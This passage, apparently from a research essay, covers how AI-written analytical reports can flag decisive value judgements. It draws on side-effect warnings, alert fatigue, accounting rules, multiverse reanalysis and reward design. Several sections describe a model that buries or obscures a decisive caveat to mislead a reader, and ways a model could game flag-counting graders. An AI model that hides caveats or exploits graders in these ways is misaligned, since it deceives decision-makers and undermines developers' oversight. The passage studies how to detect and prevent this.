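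| Drug | Severity rating with the full list | Severity rating with serious side effects only |
|---|---|---|
| Cymbalta | 5.43 | 5.62 |
| Lunesta | 4.09 | 4.41 |
| Abilify | 5.33 | 5.74 |
| Concerta | 5.13 | 5.47 |
| Xylopinol | 5.52 | 5.85 |

Across these comparisons and a supplementary study, the average difference was 0.285 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.203 to 0.366), a fairly small but consistent effect.

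The researchers think that people average the side effects instead of adding them up. Suppose the minister rated the six choices in the invented trial for importance, giving 9 to A, 4 to B, 3 to D, 2 to F and 1 each to C and E. The full list would seem more worrying than A alone if she added the ratings, for a score of 20, but much less worrying if she averaged them, for a score of about 3.3.

People who heard the full Cymbalta advertisement correctly remembered more of the serious side effects than the other group did, 3.18 on average compared with 2.78, so they hadn't simply stopped listening. Testing whether readers remember a flag would therefore not show whether they understood its importance. A minister could remember that the report measured life satisfaction and still not realise how much that mattered.

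Changing the order did not clearly help. In a separate study, people rated the side effects at 5.62 when the minor ones came first and 5.72 when the serious ones did, a difference that could easily be chance. Putting A at the top of a list may therefore do little for a minister who reads to the end. Emphasis worked much better. A third group in the Xylopinol experiment saw the serious side effects in large, bold red type and the minor ones in ordinary black type. Their average rating was 5.84, almost the same as when people saw only the serious ones. So a complete list might be safe if the decisive choice stands out, but the system would have to identify that choice.

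The paper also claims that full lists make drugs more attractive, but its evidence is weaker. The researchers found no direct effect on attractiveness. They inferred an indirect one because people who thought the side effects were less severe also liked the drug more. The participants were online volunteers rating advertisements rather than patients choosing a treatment, and readers might judge a list of value commitments differently. For example, a clear statement that the result reverses might be harder to dilute than a side effect.

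### Warnings that doctors override

When doctors order drugs, hospital software gives them many warnings about possible interactions, and they can usually override these warnings. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, reviewed 44 studies and estimated that clinicians override 79.8% of them. Alert fatigue is the usual name for the problem, though researchers don't agree on how to define or measure it.

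Overriding a warning isn't necessarily a mistake. In the same review, which had not yet been peer reviewed, the share of inappropriate overrides ranged from 3.2% in one study to over 90% in another. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* examined 38,409 alerts classed as very severe by the software at a large teaching hospital. Prescribers overrode 88.2% of them, but the pharmacists who reviewed overrides recommended a change in only 3.2% of cases. The software often didn't account for facts about the patient that made the combination safe, so most of the overrides were probably sensible. A minister who has read many needless flags would have a similarly good reason to skip the next one, even if it was decisive.

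Clinicians seem to accept at least some kinds of alerts less often when they receive more of them. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, studied 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. The likelihood that a clinician would accept a reminder about recommended care fell by 30% for each additional reminder received per visit. At that rate, a clinician who accepted 20% of reminders at three per visit would accept 14% at four and about 10% at five. Clinicians also accepted fewer reminders when more of them were repeats for the same patient.

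The researchers found no sign that clinicians got used to new reminders and stopped responding. This suggests that shortening each list would help, and that rewording old flags to look new might not. But the study compared clinicians who received different numbers of reminders, and other differences between them could explain part of the result. Clinicians who received more drug alerts also accepted more reminders, which a simple theory of overload wouldn't predict.

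A hospital in Baltimore had disappointing results when it removed less important alerts. Its software showed all the alerts for an order in one window, in the same font and colour, and some orders produced 18. In 2014 the hospital stopped showing alerts for drug interactions of intermediate severity. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) reports that the share of orders with an alert fell from 25.6% to 16.0%, while the acceptance rate rose only from 5.3% to 7.4%. Doctors may not have been paying more attention even then, because the remaining interaction alerts were all severe and doctors may always have been more willing to accept those.

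Ranking alerts may work better. *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two hospitals that used the same service to detect interactions. Doctors complied with 29% of alerts at the hospital that displayed them differently according to severity, and with 10% at the other. For the most severe alerts, the rates were 100% and 34%, but the software included hard stops for those, so that difference is weak evidence about attention. The moderately severe alerts are better evidence, and the rates for them were also 29% and 10%. The study didn't assign the hospitals at random, so something else about them could still explain the gap.

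The best evidence for fewer alerts comes from a randomised trial in nine Dutch intensive care units. Researchers adapted the software to warn only about drug combinations that were high-risk in intensive care, and staff then gave patients 12% fewer of those combinations (95% confidence interval 5% to 18%). Four of the units had not used interaction alerts before, so some of the benefit may have come from having alerts at all. Still, the trial measured which drugs patients received, which matters more than how often doctors accepted the alerts.

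### How accountants define obscured information

International accounting standards treat a sufficiently unclear disclosure much like a missing one. The International Accounting Standards Board, whose standards companies in many countries follow, calls information "material" if leaving it out could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of certain readers, including investors and lenders. The board's *Definition of Material* (2018) extended this test to obscuring information, which means communicating it in a way that affects those readers much as omitting or misstating it would.

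The IASB gives five examples of how this can happen, and each has an equivalent in the invented trial.

| How a company can obscure information | Equivalent in the trial |
|---|---|
| Uses vague or unclear language | "Results varied by outcome measure." |
| Scatters the information | The measure is on page 3, mood is on page 14 and the minus sign is in Appendix C |
| Combines things that are different | An average of satisfaction and mood shows a gain of 0.05 |
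| Splits up things that are similar | The report lists twelve separate emotions, none with a significant change |
| Hides important items among unimportant ones | Life satisfaction comes last in a long list |

The combined average is especially misleading because it removes the disagreement between the measures and still shows a benefit. The system could even present it as taking both views of well-being into account.

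The board made the change partly because companies were disclosing too much. Some companies told the board that they used the standards as a checklist because this made auditors and regulators less likely to challenge them, and some included doubtful items for the same reason. The old definition covered anything that "could influence" a reader, which might include almost anything. The new one covers what "could reasonably be expected to influence" the main readers of the accounts.

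Many people who commented on the draft supported the idea but said it gave them too little guidance on when unimportant information obscures something important. The IASB responded with a clearer definition and the five examples. Others objected that omitting and obscuring are ways of presenting information and don't determine whether it is important. That seems right, and it suggests that a grader should ask separately whether Choice A matters to the minister and whether the report makes this clear to her. The IPSASB (2025), which sets accounting standards for public bodies, has since aligned its guidance with the IASB's definition.

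The definition assumes that readers have a reasonable knowledge of business and study the accounts diligently. A grader who assumed the same of the minister might accept a clear note on page 14. A better assumption is that she reads the headline and about a page of summary, unless there is evidence that she reads more.

Another rule requires auditors to select what they disclose. Since 2019, auditors of large American listed companies have had to describe any "critical audit matters", which concern material accounts or disclosures and required especially challenging, subjective or complex judgement. They must explain why each matter was critical and how the audit dealt with it. The rule picks out matters that were hard for the auditor, which may differ from those that would change an investor's decision. In the trial, the system might have struggled with the dropouts and chosen life satisfaction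 easily. A similar rule could then lead it to flag D instead of A.

The rule itself requires some boilerplate, because an auditor who describes a critical matter must also state that it does not alter the overall opinion. In Britain, where auditors began to publish similar descriptions in 2013, Clive Lennox, Jaime Schmidt and Anne Thompson found that the descriptions gave investors little new information, mainly because investors already knew about most of the risks. The descriptions weren't necessarily boilerplate, since a specific description can also repeat what readers know. Unlike those investors, a minister reading about the trial for the first time has no other source for the result on mood.

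### Concealment and accident

The IASB's definition depends on how a disclosure affects readers, not on what the company intended. The same rule makes sense for grading flags, because the minister is equally misled whatever the model intended. But developers also need to know why a model buries its flags. If the cause is a flaw in the grading, correcting it may stop the behaviour, but a model that is trying to mislead readers may look for another way to do it.

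Training can produce buried flags even when the model has no intent to deceive and never considers what the minister will notice. Suppose a grader gives 1 point for mentioning Choice A, and readers give up to 0.5 more for a report that seems clear and convincing. Two drafts bury the flag and get 0.5 from readers, while two put it under the headline and get 0.2 because the finding now seems less impressive. The average total is 1.35, so training makes the buried drafts, at 1.5, more probable and the good ones, at 1.2, less probable.

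Developers could look for the cause by giving the model versions of the trial in which mood rose and seeing where it puts the flag. If it still writes "Life satisfaction was used" on page 14, it probably has a habit of describing measures that way. If it buries the measure only when the result for mood is bad, the placement is selective. Even this wouldn't prove intent, because readers who prefer impressive findings would have rewarded that pattern.

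Developers could get stronger evidence by changing what the model knows about the reader. They could keep the data the same but tell the model in some runs that the minister will cancel the scheme if she has doubts. If the model moved the flag to an appendix only in those runs, and training had never rewarded it for saving schemes, a simple writing habit would not explain the change.

They could also ask the model which of its choices, if changed, would reverse the conclusion. If it immediately names the measure of well-being, it probably already knew that this choice mattered, though it may not have been trying to hide it. If it can't name the measure, it may have been confused. Barak and colleagues found that models were more likely to fail to confess when they had broken an instruction through confusion than when they had done so intentionally, so a missing confession is weak evidence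 of deceit.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and that reasoning can provide more direct evidence. A note such as "the minister will object to this, so put it in Appendix C" would be hard to explain as an accident. Finding no such note would prove much less, since a model may not write down everything that influences its answer.

Developers could also compare saved copies of the model from different stages of training. If buried flags became common only after they introduced a grader that counts mentions, that grader is a likely cause. They could then retrain the model with a grader that reads only the first page. If the flags moved to the first page and became clear, the original problem was probably accidental. If the flags moved but became vaguer, the developers still wouldn't know whether the model was trying to hide the choice, because ordinary training could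 also produce vague flags if the new grader accepts them.

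## Finding out which choice decided the result

All of these checks depend on developers already knowing that Choice A was decisive. They do in the invented trial, because somebody ran the analysis with daily mood and put the result in a table. A grader reading a real report usually sees only the analysis that the system chose to present, so it can't tell whether a flag names the choice that mattered or a harmless one unless somebody redoes the study.

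### Rerunning the study under every choice

Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken coined the phrase "garden of forking paths" for the many analyses that researchers could have run on the same data. Multiverse analysis, which Sara Steegen and colleagues described in 2016, explores that garden systematically. Researchers list the defensible ways to analyse the data, run them all and see how the result varies. A version for finding decisive choices could go like this:

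1. Write down the conclusion to test, and the result that would overturn it.
2. List the choices behind the study and, for each one, the alternatives that a competent researcher could defend.
3. Set aside any choice that cannot affect the calculation.
4. Rerun the study under every combination of the remaining choices.
5. For each choice, compare the pairs of reruns that differ in that choice alone, and count the pairs that reach different conclusions.
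6. Ask whether people disagree about the choices with high counts because they hold different values.

In the invented trial, the conclusion is that the scheme raised well-being, and an effect of zero or below would overturn it. E drops out at step 3 because no calculation represents the view that well-being doesn't matter. C does too, because a significance threshold can't change whether an effect is above zero. The other four choices give sixteen versions of the study. The table is based on the assumption that the choices' effects add up, so switching to mood always lowers the result by 0.30.

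| Other choices changed | Life satisfaction | Daily mood |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.20 | −0.10 |
| B (extra weight for the worst off) | +0.12 | −0.18 |
| D (dropouts included) | +0.17 | −0.13 |
| F (carers counted) | +0.18 | −0.12 |
| B and D | +0.09 | −0.21 |
| B and F | +0.10 | −0.20 |
| D and F | +0.15 | −0.15 |
| B, D and F | +0.07 | −0.23 |

Eight pairs of versions differ only in A, and in all eight, changing A changes the conclusion about whether the scheme did people good. Changing only B, only D or only F doesn't change the conclusion in any of the eight pairs for each choice.

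The answer depends on the conclusion chosen in step 1. Suppose the minister wants to know whether the scheme produced a statistically significant gain, and every version is as precise as the original. An effect of 0.12 would have a p-value of about 0.08, so changing B alone would overturn the conclusion. Changing both C and D would also overturn it, but changing only one of them would not, so a grader that changed one choice at a time would wrongly clear both. With the dropouts included, the effect of 0.17 has a p-value of about 0.014, which is significant at the 5% level but not at 1%.

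Running every combination of choices used to be expensive. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) paid about 1.6 cents for each version that their AI agents ran. At that price, all 1,024 versions of a study with ten two-way choices would cost about $16. But running more versions can't supply missing data. If nobody had asked the participants about their mood, the most the AI could honestly flag to the minister is that the study didn't measure it.

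### How far AI analysts disagree

Human researchers often disagree when they analyse the same data. In a 2018 study, 29 teams investigated whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty found significant evidence of bias and nine didn't. The teams' odds ratios ranged from 0.89 (slightly lower odds of a red card for darker-skinned players) to 2.93 (almost three times the odds).

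Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, repeated this kind of study with AI analysts. They used the football data, a randomised trial of whether AI assistance makes programming tasks take longer, and American election surveys. With the surveys, the analysts tested whether people who watch more television news hold policy views closer to their declared ideology. The analysts ran on four models from 2025, two versions of Claude and two of Qwen. Each analyst cleaned the data, chose a statistical method, wrote the code, and reported whether the evidence supported the hypothesis. Another model read the full record of each run, including the code, and rejected runs with serious faults, such as invented results. Of 4,946 runs, 3,303 (67%) passed.

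The runs that passed still gave different results. On the television question, their estimates ranged from negative to positive, depending on choices such as which variables to adjust for and how to combine survey years. On all three datasets, independent runs often led to opposite conclusions about the hypothesis. Results also varied with the model used, especially on the football and programming questions.

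The researchers also varied the instructions. Some analysts got a neutral prompt, and others were told that the hypothesis was plausible or that it was implausible. A fourth group was told to search for the most supportive analysis they could defend. The last group got the same task plus a line in capitals that included "YOU MUST ACHIEVE THIS". The share of runs that supported the hypothesis differed between the sceptical prompt and the most insistent one by 34 percentage points on the television question and by 66 on the programming question. The auditor rejected more than half of the runs with the last two prompts, compared with less than a quarter of the others. Excluding the rejected runs narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

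These results probably understate how much value commitments can matter. Bertran and colleagues told every analyst exactly which quantity to estimate, so that disagreements wouldn't just come from measuring different things. That suited their purpose, but it rules out most choices like A. If they had asked AI analysts whether the part-time work scheme "improved well-being" under the same rule, the researchers themselves would first have had to choose between satisfaction and mood.

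In that study, calling a hypothesis plausible or implausible made only a modest difference. Miao and colleagues found that beliefs could matter more. They gave agents a short statement of belief, such as a favourable or unfavourable view of immigration, and told all of them to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent tried ten analyses in each of ten rounds, then picked one of the hundred to report. On whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, the average gap between the two groups of agents was 0.020, compared with 0.028 between human researchers with opposing views. A gap of 0.008 remained even after Miao and colleagues shuffled the data so that immigration had no real connection with welfare attitudes.

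The two studies may differ because agents in the second had to search for a long time. The camps' results were nearly identical in the first round, diverged as each agent decided what to try next, and diverged further at the final selection. Another model checked 160 final reports on four questions for major errors, and 137 passed. So a grader can't rely on finding a mistake in the report, and needs the results that the other analyses would have produced.

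Miao and colleagues collected 4,392 analyses of the immigration question that had passed the check, and 71% of them gave a negative effect. The most influential choice was how to measure immigration. Using the number of immigrants living in a country multiplied the odds of a positive conclusion by 0.11, while using the number arriving multiplied them by 5.3. But no single choice fully separated the positive results from the negative ones the way A does in the invented trial. Given one positive and one negative analysis, a statistical model that used all the choices would rank them correctly about 92% of the time. In studies like this, an informative flag may have to describe a combination of choices.

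They also propose the *m*-value, a number for how unusual a reported result is. It is twice the share of defensible analyses whose results are at least as extreme in the same direction. The invented report's +0.20 is the highest of sixteen results, so if all sixteen are equally likely, its *m*-value is 2 × 1/16, or 0.125. A grader would learn from this that the system had reported the most flattering version available, but not that the measure of well-being was responsible. A typical result can also depend on a decisive choice.

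Readers seldom do this checking themselves. In *Agentic Path Maps*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people with some statistical training what they believed about a research question, showed them AI-generated analyses, and asked again. Each participant saw a single analysis with an extreme result for one question, and three or nine analyses for another. Participants' beliefs moved 0.28 less towards the extreme result when they saw several analyses (95% interval 0.15 to 0.41), on a scale where 0 is no movement and 1 is all the way. When asked what they would try next, they rarely suggested specific alternatives.

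Showing nine analyses instead of three added little. That suits a flag, which has room for one or two alternatives at most. However, participants found several analyses harder to take in than one. The researchers also excluded extreme values of their main measure, which they hadn't planned to do. The alternatives were statistical, so the experiment doesn't show how people respond when an alternative reflects different values.

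### Choices that nobody listed

The procedure can find a decisive choice only if somebody has listed it. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) describes a system that builds the list from finished analyses instead of writing it in advance. Language models read the code and report of each analysis, record every decision they find, and combine decisions that do the same thing but are described differently. They then group rival options into "forks" by asking whether one competent analyst could do both in a single script. Including the dropouts and excluding them would normally be rival options, but excluding them and using a 5% threshold would not, because an analyst can do both.

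The researchers applied the system to 204 AI analyses of the football question from Bertran and colleagues' study and 19 analyses by the original human teams. It found 317 forks, most of which only a few analyses had reached. The researchers called 17 of them pivotal, meaning that at least a quarter of the analyses reached the fork and its "effective number of options" was above 1.5. That number is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares of analyses taking each option. It is 2 if analyses split evenly between two options, and about 1.2 if 90% take one and 10% the other.

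A fork can be "pivotal" in this sense without deciding the result, because the definition doesn't take the result into account. Analysts don't even have to disagree at the fork. Analyses that never reach it count as taking an extra option, so a fork also scores 2 if half the analyses reach it and all of those resolve it the same way. In the invented trial, B could easily be pivotal if analysts were divided about fairness, although it never changes the direction of the effect.

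To see which choices mattered, Balaji and colleagues fitted a statistical model that predicted each AI analysis's verdict from its choices, then divided the credit for the predictions among those choices. The method for calculating standard errors, which determine how precise an estimate appears, got the most credit, about a quarter of the total. The choices predicted the verdict moderately well in analyses the model hadn't seen, explaining about 29% of the variation. They explained only about 8% of the variation in the size of the effect.

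This attribution is observational, as the researchers acknowledge. Analysts who prefer one kind of standard error may also make other choices differently, and the model can't fully separate the effects. A developer could use the system to identify choices that may have decided the result, then rerun the study with only one of them changed. The rerun would also supply the alternative result, which the flag needs. ForkSCOPE's viewer hides which direction each option pushes a result, so that nobody can use it to pick options that give the answer they want. The minister needs this information, but only after the system has settled on its analysis.

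The strongest argument for building the list from the analyses is that a fixed list can miss a lot. Bertran and colleagues had sorted the decisions in the same AI analyses into 21 types. According to Balaji and colleagues, 33% of the 1,120 decisions didn't fit any of them, and in one example such a decision changed the conclusion. A grader with a checklist of 21 possible value commitments might likewise give full marks to a report that flagged none of the choices that mattered, because they weren't on the checklist.

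A grader that reads only the report will also miss some choices, because analysts don't write everything down. From the reports alone, Balaji and colleagues' system recovered about 64% of the decisions in the AI analysts' code and 53% of those in the human teams' code. A grader should therefore see the code as well. Even with the code, the list of forks won't be exact. Repeating the grouping stage on identical input gave between about 281 and 317 forks, though the widely used ones were stable. In two complete runs, all 40 forks reached by more than ten analyses in one run appeared identically in the other.

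### Questions without a dataset

The minister may also ask an AI system questions that have no data to reanalyse, such as whether a government should try to make people happier at all. *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extends multiverse analysis to such questions. Its system turns a question such as "Should we fear death?" into a tree of decisions. The user sees each decision as a question with several options, such as whether to begin with what death takes away or with how it feels to know that we will die. Each option has an underlying instruction that tells the model how to continue the reasoning. Different routes through the tree end in different answers.

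One AI agent writes the tree, another tests it and a third repairs the faults. The tests are the closest thing to a definition of a decision worth showing. For each test, the table gives an invented example of a failure, based on the question of whether to extend the part-time work scheme.

| The test asks whether | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| The hidden instruction leads to one clear next step | "Consider what matters" could lead almost anywhere |
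| The option tells the user everything it commits her to | "Judge the scheme by well-being" also ignores its cost |
| Each option does something different | "Favour the worst off" appears beside "put the worst off first" |
| The options fit the user's earlier choices | She has chosen mood, and an option assumes that satisfaction matters more |
| No plausible option is missing | She can choose satisfaction or mood but not self-respect |
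| The question follows from the previous ones | The tree jumps from the scheme's purpose to the wording of a press release |

These tests would help a system describe a choice fairly. The test for missing options would have caught a report that treated life satisfaction as the only measure. But none of them checks whether people disagree about a decision or whether it changes the final answer. The trees for philosophical questions averaged 60 decisions and 140 answers, and flagging all 60 decisions would be unworkable. A developer could compare the answers that follow from each option and drop the decisions whose options lead to similar answers. The system doesn't do this, so its usefulness for choosing which decisions to flag is only inferred.

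The standards also came from only one expert each in philosophy, poetry, and the labelling of AI answers to sensitive requests. The system's tests matched the expert's verdict 91% of the time on written cases held back for testing. That suggests the system learned the expert's standards, but another philosopher might have had different ones.

Fifteen students tried the system, five in each subject. The philosophy students wrote an essay with help from ChatGPT, explored a tree for the same question and then revised the essay. One reversed their answer, one separated several readings of the question before answering it, two changed a definition or a conclusion, and one only added open questions. In the labelling task, a student noticed that a single early assumption had led to a whole group of bad answers, which is equivalent to finding Choice A. Other students found the tree overwhelming.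 Three of the five labellers became more confident in their views, and two became less confident.

Everyone used the ordinary method first, so some revisions may have come from having more time to think. But students who had already discussed a question at length with ChatGPT still found assumptions they had missed. This agrees with what Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues saw in people reading statistics.

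### Sensitivity and value are different things

Reruns measure sensitivity, or how much the result depends on a choice, but they can't show that the choice rests on a value. A good flag marks a choice that both affects the result and rests on a value, and the football analyses illustrate how easily a choice can do one without the other.

| | Changes the conclusion | Leaves the conclusion unchanged |
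|---|---|---|
| People disagree because of their values | Satisfaction or mood (A) | Equal or extra weight for the worst off (B) |
| People disagree about method, or not at all | The method for standard errors in the football study | Which of two reliable programs runs the calculation |

The same referee appears in the football data many times, and a method that doesn't account for this can make the evidence look stronger than it is. Statisticians argue about the best correction by discussing how the data arose, and a minister's views about fairness or happiness can't settle the matter.

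She should still hear about a technical choice that would overturn the conclusion. She needs a warning that the evidence is fragile, and perhaps a second statistician. Presenting the choice as a value judgement would suggest that she may pick whichever option suits her principles. Presenting a value judgement as a technical choice does similar harm, as when the report filed the result for mood under "Uncertainties".

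Some choices are hard to classify as technical or value judgements. When two methods are equally defensible, choosing between them can still mean deciding which error to risk, which Rudner would call a value judgement. Choosing between counting immigrants and counting arrivals could be a technical question about which number voters notice, or it could reflect a view about which aspect of immigration people are entitled to worry about. A useful test for borderline cases is whether two people who agreed on all the facts could still prefer different options, as they plainly could when choosing between satisfaction and mood.

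### Whose judgement fills the gap

Only people can show that a value is in dispute. Developers could assemble a panel for each kind of study, including officials who use the results and people the study is about. For the invented trial, they might ask each member which option she would choose, whether her reason concerns the facts or what matters, and whether a different result under the other option would change her decision. The panel should answer before seeing the results, since a member who already supports the scheme might otherwise choose life satisfaction because it favours the scheme.

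The developers should also record the answers by group, so that the overall percentage doesn't hide the carers' objection to F. If four of the five carers on a panel of 100 object, along with six other members, only 10% of the panel objects, although 80% of the carers do.

Ye and colleagues describe earlier systems that preserve such differences. In WeBuildAI, which decides how to allocate resources, each stakeholder builds a model of her own preferences, and the models vote on each decision. Jury Learning trains a model of every annotator so a developer can choose whose judgements the system should follow. A grader built this way could predict how carers would react to a new report without convening them again. But its predictions could be wrong, and somebody would still have to choose the jury.

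Even experts disagree about which alternatives are defensible. Miao and colleagues asked reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics or related fields whether 40 of the AI analyses contained a major error. Three reviewers judged each analysis, and at least two of the three found no major error in 78% of them. But the reviewers agreed only weakly (0.30 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Such disagreement affects which choices appear decisive. If a reviewer thinks that measuring mood is a mistake, she will remove it from the list of alternatives, and A will no longer appear to matter.

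A developer who has thousands of choices to label could write a definition of a value commitment and ask an AI model to apply it. Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) give reasons for caution in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels*. They tested nine models on five collections of online text, each with its own definition of "toxic", "hateful" or "offensive". They also asked the models to explain these concepts in their own words. Models labelled text more accurately when their explanation was close to the collection's definition.

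When a model had mislabelled something without detailed guidance, an improved prompt corrected the mistake only 34.8% of the time, and less often if the model had been confident. But when the researchers deliberately supplied a definition that was too narrow for the task, the models labelled fewer texts as toxic, and when it was too broad, they labelled more. Their confidence stayed the same in both cases. So a definition can change how many texts a model labels as toxic without correcting the particular ones it gets wrong.

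Labelling value commitments could go wrong in the same way, though the study covered only toxic language. A model that associates "value judgement" with politics might label B, because it mentions the worst off, and miss A, because life satisfaction sounds like a measurement. Casanova and colleagues recommend comparing a model's interpretation of a term with the intended definition before using the model, trying several plausible definitions, and not relying on the model's confidence. A developer should also compare the model's labels with the panel's, group by group, before letting the model label anything alone.

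### A test set with planted choices

Developers could build a test with known answers, using reruns to measure sensitivity and people to judge values. They would write a set of reports, each with its data and code, and include one decisive choice in some of them. Simulated data would make this easier, because the developers could decide in advance that mood fell while satisfaction rose. The other choices would be decoys. Five kinds of report would cover the main ways to fail the test.

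| Report | Right response | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| One decisive choice and several decoys | Flag that choice and give the result under the alternative | Whether the model finds what mattered |
| The same report, with data in which mood also rises | No flag | Whether the model checks the result or just flags familiar topics |
| A technical choice that reverses the conclusion | A warning about the evidence, not a value flag | Whether the model separates sensitivity from value |
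| Several disputed values, none of which changes the conclusion | No flag | Whether the model over-flags |
| The same data for a ministry that requires an effect of 0.15 | Also flag the weight given to the worst off | Whether the model considers the reader |

The matched pair in the first two rows is the most informative part. A model could do well on the first row alone by learning that reports about well-being usually need a flag about the measure. It would then attach the same flag to the second report, where both measures agree. Developers should also put the planted choice in the measure in some reports and in the weighting or the exclusions in others. They should keep some subjects out of training, to see whether the model can find a decisive choice in, say, a study of prisons after practising on employment and health.

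Reports with a planted choice and reports without one need separate scores. Suppose there are 100 of each. A model that flags every choice finds all 100 planted ones but gets all 100 reports without one wrong. A model that never flags does the reverse. Both would average 50%, so a combined score would not distinguish them.

The proportion of clean reports affects how developers should interpret the scores. Suppose a model finds 90% of the planted choices and wrongly flags 20% of the clean reports. If half of 200 test reports are clean, 90 of the model's 110 flags are useful, or 82%. But if only one real report in ten has a decisive choice, the model will produce 90 useful flags and 180 needless ones per 1,000 reports, so two-thirds of its flags will waste the reader's time.

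A report may contain decisive choices other than the one its developers planted. They might plant a choice about mood and fail to notice that counting carers differently would also reverse the result. A model that flagged how carers were counted would then lose marks for a correct answer. Before using a report, developers could have many AI analysts rework it freely and look for unplanned reversals. They could also show unexpected flags to the panel instead of automatically marking them wrong.

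The test would still be easier than real work in at least one way, because its developers must have thought of every planted value themselves. To test for overlooked values, they could give the model old studies whose assumptions later drew criticism, such as medical research that the women's health movement challenged, and check whether it flags what the original researchers missed. A model trained on the later criticism might reproduce it from memory, as some AI analysts repeated the published football results instead of analysing the data, so the developers would need to disguise the studies or recreate the same assumption in an invented study.

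## Rewards that make empty and surplus flags costly

Developers can use a test set with planted choices to measure how well a model flags value judgements. To train the model, they also have to turn its flags into a score, and a model can exploit every simple way of doing this. Suppose a grader already has the reruns and the panel's answers, so it can give 1 point to a flag that names a decisive choice and 0 to any other. Several rules could then discourage the other flags. Search engine evaluators have long counted only the first few results or given more credit to results near the top, and document filter evaluators have deducted points for irrelevant items. The swap test and the use of any of these rules to reward value flags are proposals, and their effects on the invented trial are worked examples, not findings.

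### The swap test

A grader can check directly whether a flag is a generic hedge. It attaches the flag to *n* unrelated reports, counts the number *f* in which the flag would still be true, and multiplies the flag's credit by

$$1-\frac{f}{n}$$

Suppose the grader tries each flag on 20 reports about subjects such as prisons, vaccines and school meals, with these invented results.

| Flag | Reports it fits | Multiplier |
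|---|---|---|
| "As with all research, these results depend on value judgements." | 20 | 0.00 |
| "We used a 5% significance threshold." | 16 | 0.20 |
| "We left out participants who dropped out." | 9 | 0.55 |
| "We did not count carers as unemployed." | 1 | 0.95 |
| "We measured well-being by life satisfaction." | 1 | 0.95 |
| "If we had used daily mood, we would have found that the scheme left people slightly worse off." | 0 | 1.00 |

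The swap test gives the generic hedge no credit. But it scores the flag about carers as highly as the one about life satisfaction, because a flag can be specific to a study without mattering to its readers. The test therefore detects empty flags but not surplus ones. It also gives too little credit to flags about common choices. If leaving out the dropouts had reversed the result, the flag about them would still lose almost half its credit because it is also true of other studies. The model could recover that credit by adding the result with the dropouts included, which would be true of almost no other study.

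A model could pass the test with an empty caveat by adding irrelevant details. "Like all research, this analysis of 1,000 people in part-time work depends on value judgements" fits none of the other reports, but the minister learns no more from it than from the generic hedge. The grader could respond by replacing the subject and numbers in the caveat with those of each other report before judging whether it fits. The padded hedge would then be true of every report, while the claim that another measure reverses the result would be false of most.

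The hardest swap is to a nearly identical report. For the invented report, that would be one describing a trial in which mood also rose. "We measured well-being by life satisfaction" would get no reward because it is true of both reports, whereas the flag saying that people would have been worse off is true only of the original. Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, trained models on similar pairs of medical prompts, which differed in one relevant fact, such as whether the patient was 40 or 60, and scored each answer against the rubric for its own prompt. Every version of their method that they tested used these pairs, so their results don't show how much the pairs helped.

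### Limits, charges and ranks

To discourage surplus flags, a developer could count only the first *L* flags. The model in the invented trial earlier estimated how likely each choice was to be decisive (A 0.60, B 0.30, D 0.15, F 0.10, C 0.08 and E 0.01). Based on those estimates, it would flag A under a limit of one, and A, B and D under a limit of three. Those three would include 1.05 decisive choices on average.

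A limit of three flags makes the model choose what to flag, but the model earns nothing for using fewer, so it will use all three even when a report has nothing worth flagging. A limit of one would also be too low for the ministry that requires an effect of 0.15, because its minister needs to hear about both A and B. And a model could put several choices into one flag: "We measured well-being by life satisfaction, weighted everyone equally and left out dropouts." The grader should therefore count choices rather than sentences.

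The alternative is to charge for each flag. If *D* is the number of decisive choices the model flags, *N* is the total number of flags and *c* is the charge, the score is

$$S = D - cN$$

A choice is then worth flagging only if its probability of being decisive is above *c*. At a charge of 0.20, the model flags A and B. On a report with no decisive choice, it does best by flagging nothing. The grader applies the charge to every flag, including good ones, so it doesn't have to work out which flags are needless.

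A model could avoid the penalty by moving its disclosures into the ordinary text, where the grader doesn't count them as flags. Sometimes this would help the reader, as when the model reports the fall in mood in the headline. But the model could also avoid the penalty by writing "Life satisfaction was used" on page 14. The grader could give credit for A only if the first page makes the reversal clear, whether in a flag or in the headline.

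Neither rule cares about order within the list. Rank-weighted credit does, because it divides the credit for the flag in place *i* by a number that grows down the list:

$$S=\sum_i \frac{d_i}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

Here *d* is 1 for a decisive choice and 0 for any other. A scores 1.00 in first place, 0.63 in second, 0.50 in third, 0.43 in fourth, 0.39 in fifth and 0.36 in sixth. Search researchers call this measure discounted cumulative gain.

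A list of all six choices with A at the top still scores 1.00, the same as A alone, yet the experiments with drug advertisements suggest that trivial items weaken serious ones whatever their order. A penalty for each flag helps, especially when combined with rank weights. At a penalty of 0.12, the model would flag A, B and D without rank weights. With them, it would stop after B, because D in third place would earn only 0.075 on average. A model could still put a well-ordered list in an appendix without losing reward, because the formula records a flag's position among the flags, not in the report. Measuring position by counting paragraphs from the top of the report would close that loophole.

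### When nothing was decisive

Under all these rules, the best possible score on a report with no decisive choice is 0. A model that ran every alternative and found nothing therefore earns no more than one that never looked. Some question-answering benchmarks deal with a similar problem by including questions that the text doesn't answer and giving credit for saying so. For value flags, the grader could give *u* points for correctly reporting that no contested choice was decisive and deduct *v* points when that report is wrong. If *q* is the probability that nothing was decisive, the model earns on average

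$$qu-(1-q)v$$

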